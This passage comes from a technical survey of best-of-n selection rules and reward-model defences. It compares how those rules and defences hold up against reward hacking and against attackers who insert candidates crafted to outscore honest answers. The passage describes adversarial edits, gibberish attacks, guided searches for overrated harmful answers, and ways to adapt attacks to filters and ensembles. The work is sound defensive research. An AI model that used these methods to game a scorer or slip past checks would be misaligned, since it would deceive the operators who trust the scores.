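where q(u) is true quality at percentile u. The left side is the derivative of V(n). For the invented scorer that fails only in the top 5%, the equation reduces to n(n + 1) = 19.5. The solution is 3.94, which rounds to the correct answer of 4. For soft selection, the condition is that percentile and true quality have zero covariance among the selected answers. As long as the covariance is positive, relying more on the score still helps.

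The derivative is zero at the bottom of a dip as well as at a peak. HedgeTune relies on the theorem that quality has at most one turning point, and that theorem holds only under the extra condition given earlier. The calibration set also has to be large enough to contain the scorer's rare errors. A flaw that occurs in one answer in 1,000 will be missing from 37% of random calibration sets of 1,000 answers.

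#### The two experiments

The first experiment used 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt, scored by a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. Khalaf and colleagues set true quality equal to the score except among the highest-scoring answers, where they made quality fall as the score rose. When this decline covered the top 5% of answers, soft selection with the best λ achieved about 10% more true quality than hard selection once n reached about 50. Both methods used the same n, so the result doesn't show that soft selection beats hard selection with a smaller n.

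The second experiment used reward models whose errors arose during training. The researchers treated a larger reward model's scores as the true scores and trained scorers with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from that model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels reversed. They tested each scorer on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers per prompt.

When quality rose and then fell, some values of n and μ gave peak quality, and soft selection with a suitable λ reached the peak without the later fall. When higher scores always went with lower quality, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scorer. The experiment shows that good settings exist, but an owner without true scores would have to find them by trial and error, using some other measure of quality.

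### Favouring answers that resemble the rest

Regularised best-of-n adds a bonus for resembling the other candidates. Jinnai and colleagues' version returns the candidate with the highest value of

sᵢ + β·(1/n)·Σ U(yᵢ, yⱼ)

where U measures how similar two answers are in meaning and β sets the size of the bonus. The system turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors as U. At β = 0 the rule is ordinary best-of-n. With a very large β, it returns the most central answer in the pool, whatever its score.

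The researchers first tried penalising answers that were improbable under the generator, which amounts to a KL penalty. This rarely improved on ordinary best-of-n. The penalty varied widely, from 627 to 5,870 across 128 answers to one question, and it treats "I will" and "I'll" as entirely different texts. Average similarity avoids both problems. It corresponds to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the pool's distribution of answers would have to move to put all its weight on the chosen answer.

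In tests of regularised selection, the scorers' rankings correlated only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of a stronger reward model that stood in for true quality. Regularised selection outperformed ordinary best-of-n in a wide range of settings with up to 128 candidates.

*From Curiosity to Caution* criticises the method as impractical for large pools because the number of comparisons grows with n². With cosine similarity, the system can avoid this problem by scaling all the vectors to the same length, averaging them once, and comparing each answer with that average.

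Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, explain why such a bonus can help. Adding it is equivalent to choosing the answer that does best if the scores contain the worst errors within some range. Their guarantees apply to a version that chooses at random, not directly to the rule above. In their tests, a simpler version that regularises by sentence length did better than the earlier methods.

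### Rejection sampling with a χ² penalty

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit the shift in the whole distribution of answers. Their rule trades the average score against the χ² divergence, which averages the squared changes in the answers' relative probabilities. The best compromise makes an answer with score s

w(s) = max(0, (s − c)/β)

times as likely as before. Answers that score below the cutoff c are never chosen, and above it the weight rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. The procedure is as follows:

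1. Draw and score n candidates.
2. Find the c at which their average weight is 1.
3. Go through the candidates one at a time, accepting each with probability w(s) divided by the weight of the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted candidate. If there is none, return one more random answer.

The strength of selection now depends on β, so n can be as large as the budget allows. Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, expected quality stays above a certain level once n is large enough, though it may still fall from an earlier peak.

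They compared the rule with hard selection at n = 8,192. The table shows the relative change in a small model's accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with no selection as the baseline.

| Scorer | Hard selection | χ² rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

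The χ² rule prevented the harm done by the weakest scorer but hardly changed the results with the better ones. Across three sets of problems, it had a higher average than hard selection in 8 of 12 comparisons, although many were too close to show which method was better. The comparisons also favour the χ² rule because the researchers picked its best β but did not tune n for hard selection.

### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar answers

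In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block correct individual scores instead of limiting the whole distribution. They argue that the χ² rule is too conservative because it restrains all unusual answers alike, including good ones. Their method, caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The training data are ordinary answers from the generator, so the prediction should be accurate for familiar answers and poor for unfamiliar ones. Caution returns the candidate with the highest value of

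score − λ·(prediction error)

where the error is the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Training requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels.

The researchers tested caution on answers from Llama 3.2 3B, with OASST as the scorer. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder problems, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at n = 512, with the best accuracy at any n in brackets.

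| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |
| Both (caution) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

On GSM8K, caution was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the reward model at n = 512. Its gain over a well-chosen cap on n is smaller, since hard selection reached 79.3% at its best n. The paper's 15.5% improvement is a relative gain that compares caution's best accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at n = 512.

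#### When the penalty works better without the scorer

On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty alone was twice as accurate as caution at n = 512. A scorer with no information about correctness would give the same accuracy at every n. Accuracy with OASST fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, so its very highest scores went almost entirely to answers marked wrong. An owner who saw this would do better to stop using the scorer for such tasks than to reduce its influence on the choice.

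The scorer's internal representations were still useful for computing the penalty. On GSM8K, replacing them with those of a random network lowered accuracy at n = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty strength. Larger predictors reproduced the scorer's representations more accurately but led to slightly worse selections, probably because they also reproduced those of unfamiliar answers well.

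Some of the penalty's success may come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt required the model to end with its answer in a fixed format. In the researchers' example, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong solution that didn't use this format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that did. If the grading program can't parse answers in the wrong format, preferring familiar answers raises accuracy even when the reasoning is no better. The very low accuracies on the two harder sets make this explanation more plausible. The main tests also leave out majority voting, another way to favour typical answers.

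### Is tuned best-of-n optimal?

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can be suboptimal even with the best possible n, while *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that it is optimal when n is well chosen. The two results are compatible because the papers define success and scoring error differently.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
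|---|---|---|
| Goal | High expected true quality | Beating an ordinary answer as often as possible |
| Scorer's error | Mean squared difference between score and true quality | How often the scorer misorders two ordinary answers |
| Result for best-of-n with the best n | Can be suboptimal | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |

Huang and colleagues write the scorer's mean squared error as ε² and compare the system with a better source of answers. Coverage, C, is how many times more likely the better source is than the generator to produce a given answer, averaged over the better source's answers. Every selection method has cases in which it falls short of the better source by at least ¼·√C·ε. The χ² rule matches this limit up to a constant factor.

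Best-of-n does worse because n must be large enough to find good answers but small enough to avoid the scorer's errors. Even with the best n, the loss can be proportional to ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Sriraman and Block aim for a high win rate, which ignores how much better or worse an answer is. Suppose that ordinary answers are all worth 50 points. A system that always returns an answer worth 51 has a win rate of 100% and an average of 51. A system that returns an answer worth 100 on 60% of prompts and one worth 49 on the rest has a win rate of only 60%, but an average of about 80. Huang and colleagues' examples against best-of-n rely on rare answers with large errors, which can change an average a lot but barely affect a win rate.

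The two measures of scoring error also differ, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not the order of the answers. Small errors can also reverse the order of many answers that are nearly equal in quality. When answers are either right or wrong, expected quality and win rate amount to the same goal, and both papers find that best-of-n with a suitable n is close to optimal.

Sriraman and Block suggest that the earlier result is an artefact of its assumptions, but their own result depends just as much on assumptions. Win rate is a reasonable goal for a chatbot whose users compare answers, but a poor one where a single terrible answer can do serious harm, because that answer counts as one ordinary loss. Both results also assume a well-chosen n, and choosing n well depends on error rates that the owner rarely knows.

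#### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block agree that too large an n can still lower quality. Their remedy is to draw n candidates, rank them by score and return one at random from the top n/M, rounded up. With M = 4 and n = 64, it picks from the top 16. If n is no larger than M, the rule is ordinary best-of-n.

The guaranteed win rate depends on M times the scorer's pairwise error, plus a term that shrinks as n grows, so a larger pool never weakens the guarantee. The paper also proves that the χ² rule's shortfall from the best win rate can be many times larger than this rule's. The paper contains no experiments, and an owner still has to choose M.

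### When one candidate comes from an attacker

All these results assume that every candidate comes from the reference distribution. An inserted candidate doesn't, so a low average error on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that its score is accurate, and HedgeTune's calibration set contains nothing like it. None of the experiments above included an inserted candidate, so the conclusions below rest on reasoning and calculation rather than measurement.

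The table shows how each rule performs with two invented scorers, whose scores are converted to percentiles. The first is the scorer that fails only in the top 5%, and the second ranks every answer perfectly. Hard selection at n = 64 is included for comparison, and the other settings are at or near the best for the first scorer. In the last column, an attacker has replaced one honest candidate with a text that outscores all the others.

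| Rule | Quality if the scorer fails in the top 5% | Quality if the scorer is perfect | Chance of returning the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard selection, n = 64 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 100% |
| Hard selection, n = 4 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 100% |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 100% |
| Soft selection, n = 64, λ = 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 7% |
| χ² rule, n = 64, β = 0.125 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 6% |
| Random choice from the top 16 of 64 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 6% |

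Capping n protects against the generator's own overrated answers but makes an inserted text more likely to win. An inserted text at the 99th percentile of honest scores wins 53% of the time in a pool of 64 and 97% in a pool of 4. Best-of-Poisson has the same weakness because its pools are small and it still takes the maximum.

Under the last three rules, a high-scoring honest answer can still win when the attacker's text scores highest. If the rule picks at random from the top 1/M of n answers, a single inserted text has about an M/n chance of winning, however high it scores. With M = 4, enlarging the pool from 64 to 1,024 answers lowers that chance from 6% to 0.4%. Even 6% may be too high if the selected answer triggers a payment or runs a program. With the same M, an attacker who can insert 16 texts that outscore every honest answer fills the whole top group in a pool of 64 and always wins.

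This protection also depends on how the system handles the scores. TOMPA's gibberish scored about 26 points above GPT-5's answers on average. Soft selection with λ = 1 on those raw scores would return the gibberish almost every time. Under the χ² rule, a text whose lead exceeds nβ gets all the weight. Converting scores to percentiles prevents both failures. The top-fraction rule uses only the order of the scores, so it needs no conversion. With the χ² rule, the system should also shuffle the candidates, because a text with the highest possible score is certain to win if it comes first.

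Rules that reward typical answers should work better against gibberish than against a carefully written false answer. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the bonus in regularised best-of-n can offset a lead of at most 2β points. Caution's penalty has no such limit and may well be large for gibberish. But suppose an attacker adds to the jacket pool a sixth answer that gives the price as $48 in the same plain style as B. If it scores 3.5 and has B's penalty of 0.2, it wins under both hard and penalised selection, and soft selection with λ = 1 returns it half the time.

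An attacker who can read the penalised scores could also search for text that is both overrated and familiar, much as Qian adapted an attack to a reranker. Yu, Wu and Block leave adversarial prompts to future work.

*Best-of-Majority* can be used when answers are short enough to match. It discards answers that are rare in the pool, then ranks the rest by score. A single inserted answer of $48 would be discarded whatever its score, unless the generator often made the same mistake. Otherwise, the attacker would need to insert enough copies to make the answer common.

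## Defences that make the scorer harder to deceive

Changing the selection rule does not correct the scorer's mistakes. Whoever controls the scorer can also try to remove some of them by training it on attacks, editing its weights, combining it with other scorers or filtering the texts it reads.

Tests on old attack texts can make any of these defences look better than it is, because an attacker who knows about the defence can search for a new text that gets past it. Rerunning the attack on the defended scorer is more informative.

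### Penalising attacked copies of a text

Adversarial training adds attacked texts to a scorer's training. Tamber and colleagues take each text in a training batch, alter a copy as an attacker might, and score both versions. If the original scores s and the copy scores s′, they add a penalty, known as a squared hinge, to the ordinary loss:

w · max(0, s′ − s)²

where w sets its strength. The penalty is zero if the copy scores no higher than the original. A rise of half a point costs 0.25w and a rise of two points costs 4w, so training concentrates on the largest mistakes. Nobody has to label the copies, since a misspelling or an unrelated sentence should never make a text better.

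Each copy contains only one edit, while a real attack makes dozens or hundreds. Training on single edits can still help, because if no single edit to any text ever raised its score, no series of edits could either. But the training covers only edits to ordinary texts, not to texts that earlier edits have garbled, and it doesn't remove every mistake. If even one edit in 100 raises the score, the attack, which tries 256 variants at each step, has a 92% chance of finding at least one that does.

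The researchers trained their 3-billion-parameter reward model in several ways. One method, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts each token's vector slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, without changing any words. Combined training applies PGD to every text, along with either a misspelling, a HotFlip swap or an inserted sentence, chosen at random. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

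| Trained against | Misspellings | HotFlip swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Misspellings | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
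| All four | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Combined training made misspellings and HotFlip swaps much less successful, but plausible word swaps still worked 97% of the time. None of the training used plausible word swaps, so that result shows how well the defence works against an unfamiliar attack.

Combined training made attacks with plausible word swaps slower, which the success rates do not show. These attacks took 83 steps on average after the training, up from 49, which raises the number of score queries from about 12,000 to 21,000. The increase matters to an attacker who has to query the owner's system, but much less to one who has downloaded the scorer.

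Combined training used a moderate penalty. HotFlip training alone, with a penalty 32 times as strong as the one in the table, lowered the success rates for the three kinds of edit further, to 30%, 42% and 90%. Inserted sentences still succeeded 1.0% of the time.

These gains came with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Averaged over two sets of preference tests, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9% with combined training, while in a larger reward model with 8 billion parameters it rose from 66.9% to 67.8%. The researchers also used the larger models to train generators. An LLM judge chose the defended scorer's generator in 46% of comparisons and the other generator in 40% to 43%.

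#### Why edits and insertions need separate training

Training against edits does not reliably protect against insertions. The reranker is the clearest example. Training it against misspellings did not lower the success rate of inserted sentences, which was 21.1% before and 23.0% after. Training it against inserted sentences lowered that rate to 0.2%, but the success rate of misspellings rose slightly, from 94% to 96%.

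A likely reason is that the two attacks exploit different mistakes. Misspellings and HotFlip swaps damage the words of a text, so a scorer can learn to stop rewarding damaged words. An inserted sentence is well written and leaves the rest of the text intact, so the scorer has to recognise that the sentence is irrelevant to the prompt. Training on insertions did give the reward model some protection against edits, but the researchers don't establish why it didn't do the same for the reranker.

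The tests of edits are demanding because the researchers reran the search against each trained scorer, using its scores and, for HotFlip, its weights. The test of insertions is weaker because the researchers picked the new sentences at random from the same sources as the training sentences. At a success rate of 0.03%, an attacker who tried 100 such sentences would have about a 3% chance of finding one that works, if the attempts were independent. An attacker who wrote sentences to suit the prompt might do much better.

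Master-RM, the judge that Zhao and colleagues trained to reject near-empty answers, had the same limitation when it faced strings from a new search.

### Rounds of attack and retraining

Some flaws appear only in whole answers, so a scorer can't learn about them from training on single edits. Adv-RM trains a language model to attack a reward model and uses the complete bad answers it produces for retraining. Bukharin and colleagues pair each successful attack with an ordinary answer that the reward model scores above average, and label the ordinary answer as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. Then they train a new attacker against it and repeat the process.

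After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. This is a meaningful test because each attacker could learn from the latest reward model's scores. But every attacker used the same method, so the result doesn't cover the answers Adv-RM can't find, namely those that both of its reward models overrate. Tamber and colleagues also point out that the Adv-RM experiments did not test the retrained models against standard attacks such as word swaps.

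Gibberish like TOMPA's is another gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding TOMPA's texts to a reward model's training but leave this to future work.

The retrained reward models were harder to exploit when Bukharin and colleagues used them to train generators. The generators' quality stayed above its starting level for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a test that used a larger reward model to measure true quality, peak quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. A similar effect in best-of-n would let an owner use larger pools safely, but the researchers did not test this.

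Accuracy on the original RewardBench test rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. Using more than about 1,000 attack pairs lowered the quality of the trained generators, perhaps because the attacks were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them. The full procedure took 672 hours of computing on A100 chips, three times as much as is ordinarily needed to train a reward model and a generator.

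### Using a reward model to find its own mistakes

REFORM generates new training examples with less compute because it doesn't train an attacker by reinforcement learning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) explain in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* that the difficulty is finding answers that are clearly good or clearly bad but that the reward model scores wrongly. They use one model to determine the answer's quality and the reward model to steer its wording.

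To find an overrated bad answer, they first train a generator on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each position, they take its most likely next tokens and choose the one with the highest value of

r + α·log P

where r is the reward model's score for the answer so far with that token added, P is the token's probability under the generator, and α controls how much fluency matters. To find an underrated good answer, they start from a generator trained on the normal preferences and choose tokens that lower the score. In one published example, a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals scored −1.2, while a harmful answer to the same request scored 2.1.

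They apply this search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model orders most confidently. If a new version of the good answer scores below the original bad one, or a new version of the bad answer scores above the original good one, it becomes part of a new training pair. They then retrain the reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs together. Continuing to train the existing model on only the new pairs lowered its accuracy on one dataset from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely better than chance.

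Full retraining lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these differences could be due to chance. In the 2026 version of the paper, Pathmanathan and Huang report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average.

This figure is weak evidence about attacks on best-of-n. The researchers had a language model make test answers wordier, repeat or capitalise harmful words, or misspell them. Their formula measures how often an altered good answer loses to a bad one, whereas an attacker who inserts a candidate tries to make a bad answer win. REFORM does train on overrated bad answers, so it may help against such an attacker, but the figure doesn't measure this.

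The four alterations were also fixed in advance. An attacker who knew about REFORM could run the same guided search on the retrained model. Pathmanathan and Huang used the retrained model to choose among 16 ordinary answers, and the chosen answers were about as harmless as before, or slightly more so. This shows that retraining did not damage normal selection, but none of the 16 answers came from an attacker.

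### Editing the scoring head

A reward model usually turns a text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state h, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. The weights form a vector w, called the scoring head. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes only this vector.

They start from pairs in which the reward model prefers a flawed answer to a good one. For each kind of flaw, they average the difference between the two hidden states, which gives a direction associated with being deceived in that way. If P is the projection onto the space spanned by these directions, the new scoring head is

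w_new = w − αPw

At α = 1, the edit removes the influence of those directions on the score. Larger values reverse that influence, so features the scorer used to reward now lower an answer's score. The researchers chose values between 1.1 and 2.5 for their eight reward models, so every edit reversed the influence.

A simplified example shows the risk of overcorrecting for tone. Suppose a scorer gives accuracy a weight of 2 and confident tone a weight of 1. A plain answer with accuracy 1 and tone 0 scores 2.0, but a confident answer with accuracy 0.6 and tone 1.2 scores 2.4 and wins. Removing the weight on tone lowers the confident answer's score to 1.2, so the plain answer wins. With α = 1.5, however, the weight on tone becomes −0.5. A fully accurate answer in the same confident tone then scores 1.4 and loses to a plain answer with accuracy 0.8, which scores 1.6.

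#### The results on RewardHackBench

Liu and colleagues also built a test set, RewardHackBench, with 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one flawed, of which 784 pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Lawyers drafted or revised the good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to introduce a single flaw, such as an invented authority, a missing step of reasoning or a deleted caveat. The rewritten answers have nearly the same average length as the originals, so a scorer can't identify the flawed ones by length.

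Before editing, the eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. Some did much worse on particular flaws. When the flawed version left out caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. An attacker could exploit this weakness without any search by writing with unjustified certainty.

HARVE targeted the three or four professional kinds of flaw on which each model did worst, using about 20 training pairs per kind. The table shows the average over the eight models.

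| Test | Original | Best of two fine-tuning mixtures overall | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flaws | 62% | 70% | 86% |
| Other flaws in RewardHackBench | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| RM-Bench, hard questions | 56% | 57% | 62% |

These averages come from the paper's full results. Its text reports a smaller gain on the targeted flaws, 21 points instead of 24. The text also reports that performance on the other flaws improved for all eight models, but in the full results it fell by up to 1.9 points for three of them. The gain on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers considered performance on that test when they chose α.

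There is little evidence on deliberate attacks. All the test pairs existed before the edit, and nobody searched for new text that the edited scorer overrates. The edit removes at most four directions from a hidden state with a thousand or more dimensions, which leaves many others that a search could exploit. Liu and colleagues did not use the edited scorers for best-of-n selection or to train a generator.

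### Combining several scorers

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models and combines the results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of doing this: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

mean − λ · variance

The table shows how they work on three invented candidates, with λ = 0.5.

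| Candidate | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Bad answer that one scorer overrates | 1.0, 1.2, 6.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Bad answer that all three overrate | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

If the pool contains only the first two candidates, the mean picks the bad one and the other two rules pick the good one. If the third candidate is also in the pool, it wins under every rule.

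In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five small reward models on pools of up to 12,500 answers, using a larger reward model to measure true quality. Ensembles improved the quality of the selected answer by about 30%, or by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Best-of-n showed no over-optimisation when answers were ranked by the ensemble's lowest score or penalised mean, but it did with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. These gains were measured at the largest n, where a single scorer's performance may already be well below its peak, so the advantage over a single scorer with a sensible cap on n would be smaller.

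#### Errors that all the scorers share

Coste and colleagues' five reward models started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed used in later training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this makes the reward models too alike. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and trained five reward models from each, giving 25 for every task and model size.

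The 25 scoring models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining tended to overrate the same winning answers. Ensembles therefore worked better when their members had different pretraining, though pretraining several models is expensive.

Even in these ensembles, the scorers had errors in common. Generators trained against them wrote summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too long when the goal was general quality. Assistants trained against them overused stock answer formats.

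Using the lowest score also requires the models' scores to be comparable, but Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between each model's scores. One model's scores may therefore all be ten points below another's. The lowest score would then always come from that model, and the others would have no effect. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. They still found that the lowest score worked less well than the mean, the median or a mean with a penalty for disagreement.

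Later work explains these limits but does not remove them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors cancel out but their shared bias remains. Penalising disagreement may also add noise to choices among ordinary answers, since Bukharin and colleagues found almost no link between disagreement and quality in such answers.

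#### Attackers who can read the combined score

None of these studies had an attacker write a candidate to deceive a whole ensemble. The closest test is reinforcement learning, where the generator can adapt to the combined score. Coste and colleagues found that using the lowest score or the penalised mean reduced over-optimisation in this setting, but eliminated it only when they also added a small KL divergence penalty. They had found no over-optimisation with either rule in best-of-n, where the generator does not adapt.

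An ensemble should be more useful against an attacker who can practise on only one of its members. Adv-RM's attacks on either of the two Nemotron reward models failed against the other, so a system that took the lower of the two scores would probably have rejected many of them. But an attacker who knows all the members can run the same search on the combined score. If the scorers are public models, keeping the list of members secret gives some protection, but only until the attacker guesses it.

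### Screening out odd text

The owner can also remove strange candidates before scoring. TOMPA's texts mix fragments of several languages with repeated programming terms, so a perplexity filter, which discards improbable text, would probably catch them. There seems to be no published test of this on a pool of candidate answers.

False alarms do less harm in best-of-n than in many other systems because the remaining candidates can still supply an answer. A filter that discards the strangest 5% of honest answers leaves about 61 of 64 candidates, so the owner can use a strict limit. False alarms do more harm if the discarded answers share a trait, such as being in a less common language or containing code. The penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution* is a gentler form of screening.

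A filter could also reject any answer that scores higher than honest answers normally do. That would probably stop TOMPA's gibberish in its present form. But an attacker who knew the limit could submit text that scores just below it and still beats most honest candidates. Attackers may not need to adapt, since the padded and reordered solutions of Shihab and colleagues already scored within the normal range.

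Attackers can also adapt to a filter for improbable text. For instance, they could add a penalty for improbable wording to TOMPA's training, like the one JudgeDeceiver uses. The penalty might make the attack weaker or slower, but nobody has measured by how much.

Fluent attacks, such as the sentences inserted by Bigdeli and colleagues, should mostly pass such a filter without being adapted to it. The $48 answer in the jacket example is plainly written, so a filter could remove it only by working out the price.
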